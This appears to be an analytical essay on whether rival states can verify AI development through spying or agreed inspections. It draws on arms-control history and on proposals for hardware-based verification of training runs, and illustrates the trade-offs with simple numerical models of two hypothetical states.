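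The AI Frontiers commentary argues that states cannot observe each other's AI work well enough for spying to steady a race. Chips are hard to count, progress may come in bursts that are over before anyone has understood them, and the work may be scattered over a dozen or more laboratories. A state could lose its independence if it misses a real bid for dominance, or start a war if it sees a bid where there is none. For example, American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. China would also have good reason to spread false information that made its progress look slower, since that would protect it from sabotage.

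Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that MAIM lacks the clear red line that nuclear deterrence has. Nobody has to debate whether a nuclear attack has taken place, but governments could argue for a long time about whether a training run is a bid for dominance.

The balance between missed warnings and false alarms depends on how much a state already fears its rival. Suppose Birch's government thinks there is a 5% chance that Alder will make a bid for dominance this year. Birch's spies would detect a real bid 80% of the time, but would raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. Birch counts a successful bid as a loss of 100 and an unjustified attack on Alder as a loss of 20. If we ignore any loss from a justified attack, Birch does better to attack whenever the chance of a real bid is above one in six.

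Without spies, Birch's estimate stays at 5% and it leaves Alder alone. With spies, an alarm raises the estimate to about 30% and Birch attacks, although seven in ten such alarms are false. If Birch had started at 20%, it would have attacked without spies. With them, it would receive a report that all was quiet about three-quarters of the time, which would lower its estimate to about 5%, and it would hold back. Spies with the same error rate therefore provoke attacks by a calm government and prevent attacks by a frightened one. Greater accuracy would help the calm government most. If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, about four in five of that government's alarms would be real.

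Accurate information can provoke an attack too. Officials in Washington and Beijing can both buy pictures of Horinger and Colossus 2. Those in Washington could take the comparison as a sign that there is time for more safety tests, while those in Beijing could see a rival site fourteen times as large and conclude that waiting may be dangerous. Better pictures would strengthen both conclusions. They also show exactly where the buildings are, and Schelling's caution that a satellite used for warning can become a targeting aid applies at least as well to data centres as to airfields.

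Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agreed that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argued that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects anyway. In their view, a recognised strategy would at least let states exchange warnings and take limited steps before drastic ones, and would give them a reason to accept inspections that could later supplement spying.

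They also proposed a red line, AI research done entirely by AI systems. They thought rivals would have time to react, since most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence. Deterrence can work even without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems to want to test how destructive it would have to be.

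Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that governments will watch each other whatever anyone recommends, but it is less clear that adding a threat of sabotage makes the watching more calming. Fully automated research inside a laboratory might look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre. A company that feared sabotage would also have less reason to publish the kind of figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026.

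The threat also makes ordinary security look suspicious. Hendrycks and Khoja note that security at most AI laboratories is very lax, which lets well-resourced states see inside, and they want developers to avoid protections that rivals could take as a drastic escalation. If a state used such protections anyway and refused to negotiate, they would count that as confirmation of hostile intentions. But a laboratory protecting its model weights from theft would take many of the same precautions, and a rival might not be able to tell whether they were meant to stop thieves or to shut rivals out.

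## Can rivals check on each other without exposing their secrets?

Inspectors could find out whether a heavily guarded AI laboratory is hiding work that breaks an agreement or only protecting its model weights. But they would also learn where the laboratory keeps the weights and how it guards them, so a visit that reassures one government could endanger the other.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explained how this transparency-security trade-off can prevent an agreement. The usual explanation for why rivals seldom limit their weapons is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman thought this was incomplete, because a complying government could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect wherever it liked, and they wanted to know why governments refuse.

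### Too little access and too much

An agreement must give the monitoring side enough access to catch cheating often enough that it isn't worth the risk, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to break the agreement and use what it learned in an attack or an arms race. If deterring cheating requires more access than that upper limit allows, no level of access will work.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Birch has promised not to start any secret training runs, and Alder's inspectors check. Birch gains 6 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if it is caught. If the inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, cheating is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 4*q* to Birch, so it has no reason to cheat once *q* reaches 60%. Keeping the agreement is worth 5 to Alder. Breaking it is worth 2 + 4*q*, because Alder also learns more about Birch's weaknesses from inspections that catch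 more cheating. Alder therefore keeps the agreement as long as *q* is no more than 75%, and inspections that catch between 60% and 75% of cheating leave neither side with a reason to break the agreement.

Now suppose Birch's data centres also do military work. Each visit then reveals more, and breaking the agreement is worth 2 + 6*q* to Alder. The maximum falls to 50%, but Birch will still behave only if its chance of being caught is at least 60%. No agreement is possible, even though both sides would gain from one.

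More monitoring is needed when cheating is quick or brings a large advantage. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less to the balance of power if the country already has a hundred. A secret training run that might set off an intelligence explosion would be more like the first hidden bomb under a complete ban. Rivals can tolerate less monitoring when what inspectors need to see is close to other secrets.

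Sometimes spying alone can provide the minimum information rivals need to check on each other. The great powers limited their large warships between the world wars without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and usually stood in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another". Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have checked what a factory was making, and Britain didn't want them to see how far its military stocks had run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" might make France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The naval limits lasted until the mid-1930s, but the powers never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies.

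### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to a sample of the unexplained tremors. The American negotiator Dean explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that the Americans had asked for one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists thought there were at most 60 a year in their country, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and wanted up to 20. Research on detection later let the United States reduce its request to between eight and ten, and then to seven.

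The Soviet Union offered two or three inspections. Dean thought this was almost useless, because the United States would never dare to use its last inspection, and after the first one its officials would argue over whether to use the others. Khrushchev believed Dean had already hinted at accepting two to four, which Dean denied.

Soviet officials thought the inspectors would be spies. In the spring of 1963 they prepared a message for Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, asking why they should reward the United States for signing a treaty by letting it spy on Soviet territory (State Department, *Message From the Soviet Ministry of Foreign Affairs to the Soviet Ambassador*). President Kennedy had already offered, in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site.

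In July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, the American envoy Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. When Harriman said that the United States had no plans to spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, but Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

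Khrushchev did have something to hide. He later admitted that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). His suspicion also had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers".

The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side needed inspectors to detect them. Underground tests continued and became routine.

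The gap between three and seven inspections was only one of the obstacles, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. In April he and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve", but that they also had to settle how inspectors would work, as the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) records. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing no matter how well inspections worked. Doubts about verification gave people who already opposed a ban a convenient argument against it.

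### From missile silos to data centres

In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what AI negotiators could learn from arms control, Daley (2026) contrasts missile silos with biological laboratories. Satellites can check silos without revealing much else, but inspectors have to go inside a laboratory to learn what a fermenter is producing, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. Daley takes the comparison from Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who argue that a technology is harder to control when its military and civilian uses look alike and when civilian industry depends on it.

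According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger inspections in 1991 mainly to keep its own biodefence work secret, even after it learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme had been.

A data centre has some of the features of both. Its buildings and power supply are easy to see, but the same chips can be used to train a banned model, answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain amount of computation and let a joint technical body monitor it. Both could still train whatever they liked, but each would have warning of the other's large runs.

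Suppose two governments, Alder and Birch, sign this agreement. The inspectors ask Birch how many chips it has, how it connects them, how heavily it uses them and what passes through its networks. Birch's security service objects that the answers would show Alder how quickly Birch could mobilise its chips in a crisis and which sites do military work. Even if Alder received only a short statement that each run was within the rules, it could combine those statements with satellite pictures and power readings to work out how often Birch's researchers run experiments. Alder could also store the records and study them again in a few years with better AI.

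So Birch hands over only yearly totals. Alder's analysts can no longer rule out that Birch has split one large run among several companies. Politicians in Alder who disliked the agreement from the start call it unverifiable and demand that inspectors see more. Birch's security service sees this demand as proof that Alder wanted to spy all along, and it restricts access further.

Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach. If Alder's AI can detect more hidden runs, it can also learn more secrets from each record, so Birch has a reason to hand over fewer records.

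No AI negotiation has tested this argument, but governments have escaped a similar spiral at least once. In the early 1980s the US proposed that inspectors looking for intermediate-range missiles could go anywhere in the US or the Soviet Union at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. They nicknamed the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because even a breakfast cereal factory would be open to inspection. The CIA wanted to give up inspections altogether.

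The most difficult site was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, a missile the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the missile's closed container and show little else. Soviet leaders meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987, although Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

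### Proving compliance without handing over the model

A comparable scanner for AI would have to show that a training run followed the rules without revealing the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how such a scanner might work. It deliberately makes the problem hard by assuming that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same technology.

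The simplest check is to count chips. Suppose an agreement limits each training run to 10²⁷ operations, and each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the limit, while one with 100,000 chips would need less than ten months. Inspectors can therefore tolerate some missing chips. But if better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, the 10,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in less than ten months without breaking the limit. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

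Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. To verify that, both sides need to trust the hardware and software that produce the evidence. Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides inspect this equipment together and then monitor it continuously. Nobody can examine the whole of an advanced AI chip without destroying it, and a new monitoring feature inside the chip might have a hidden purpose. A separate device that records network traffic could be much simpler, and the two sides could even make it together in an older chip factory.

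The most ambitious part of the plan uses confidential computing, a way to run a program on private data so that others see only the result but can confirm which program ran. Some leading AI chips already support it. As Birch trains a model, its chips or network devices produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the code and data. The string doesn't reveal the code or data, but it won't match if Birch later submits different ones.

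Birch then sends an encrypted copy to a neutral data centre, which the two governments built and guard together so that neither can read what is inside. A program that both have reviewed checks whether the copy matches the string and whether the run obeyed the rules. Alder can add secret tests that Birch can't prepare for. Only the results leave the building. A single yes or no reveals little, but Alder might learn a great deal from thousands of well-chosen tests, so the agreement would also have to limit them.

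Governments could begin tracking chips now. Harack and colleagues thought governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Simple network devices might be ready after several months of concentrated work, although nobody knows what it would cost to install them everywhere. New features inside AI chips would take several years.

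Nobody has shown that such a system could withstand a hostile state. Harack and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including whether confidential computing can survive extremely sophisticated cyberattacks and how to build a neutral data centre that is safe from everyone. Daley mentions an experiment that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but calls success against a hostile state "conjecture". In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which is another reason for caution because the whole plan depends on encryption.

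### Inspectors compared with spies

| | Agreed checks | Spying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good at declared sites if the equipment works, poor elsewhere | Patchy, but can reach undeclared sites |
| Credibility | Both sides can examine the same evidence | The accuser can rarely show how it knows |
| What else it reveals | Negotiators can set limits beforehand | Whatever the spy can reach, perhaps including model weights |
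| If it uncovers a violation | The agreement can say what happens next | The accuser must risk its source or keep quiet |
| If the other side notices the watching | It already expects it | It may retaliate and tighten security |

Spies are badly suited to checking rules about computation. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled hackers could reliably track everything that happens in a rival's data centres. A spy might learn that a laboratory is planning a very large run, but could hardly confirm every month that all its other runs stayed within the limit. An agreed verification system could confirm this if it worked, but only for computers that Birch had declared.

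Acting on a spy's report can also expose the source, which makes the next violation harder to detect. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who call this a disclosure dilemma. Publicizing a violation may also give other countries less reason to obey the treaty.

### Can spies help the inspectors?

A country could hide a data centre from inspectors by leaving it off its list of sites, so Harack and colleagues want governments to keep using satellites and intelligence agencies alongside agreed checks. Under Daley's scheme, the joint body could ask to visit a site when evidence suggested a violation. An intelligence agency might point it to an unexplained building, and inspectors could then confirm what was there without exposing the original source.

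Iraq shows how valuable inside information can be. After the 1991 Gulf War, it hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years. The inspectors discovered the hidden part only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

Iraq also shows how spying can ruin inspections. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to enter them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons also handled his personal security.

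Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which senior American officials took as evidence that it still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between transparency and security. That is hard to prove, because the American government had been trying to overthrow Saddam for years. But his fear that inspections would help his enemies was well founded.

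The earlier example with Alder and Birch shows how spying can help or hurt. When Birch's data centres did military work, the inspectors had to catch 60% of cheating, but Alder would break the agreement if the inspectors could catch more than 50%. Suppose Alder also has spies who independently catch 30% of cheating. The inspectors now need to catch only about 43%. The other 57% gets past them, and the spies miss 70% of that, so 40% of cheating goes undetected. Since 43% is below the 50% maximum, spying makes an agreement possible.

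But the spies may also collect information that would help Alder attack. If breaking the agreement were worth 3 + 6*q* instead of 2 + 6*q*, Alder would be tempted to break it whenever the inspectors could catch more than about 33% of cheating. The inspectors need to catch 43%, so an agreement is impossible again.

Spying therefore helps most when it finds hidden sites and reveals little about the declared ones. A satellite picture of an unexplained building does this much better than a spy on the inspection team, who also gives the other side a good reason to expel every inspector. However, spying and inspection are hard to keep separate because the government that employs the spies usually chooses some of the inspectors.

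### A leader that expects to win for good

All of this assumes that both sides want an agreement. Daley acknowledges that a country which expects a lasting and decisive advantage from its lead has no reason to help its rival see what is coming. Such a country would have even less reason to tolerate spies, who might steal the technology as well as report on it. An agreement to exchange warnings is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

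In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals could always reach an agreement if monitoring could detect cheating without revealing other secrets, however much one of them stood to gain by cheating. Monitoring could then be as thorough as necessary. Even if the other side could respond only slowly, a cheater would gain no more than it could have without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of the race by keeping to the deal.

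In the model, though, the side that gives up arming receives concessions in return. A country about to dominate the world would want a very large concession, and it is hard to see what a rival in second place could offer. The concession needed also depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the race is. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leader and a disaster is worth nothing. If the leader is sure of winning but sees a 5% risk of disaster, racing is worth 95, and an agreement would have to offer more than that. If it sees a 40% risk, racing is worth 60, so the agreement would only have to offer more than 60.

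The leader in an AI race can refuse inspectors, but it can only make spying harder, not prevent it. Its own spies could make an agreement less likely, because if they report that it is far ahead, it may decide it does not need a treaty.
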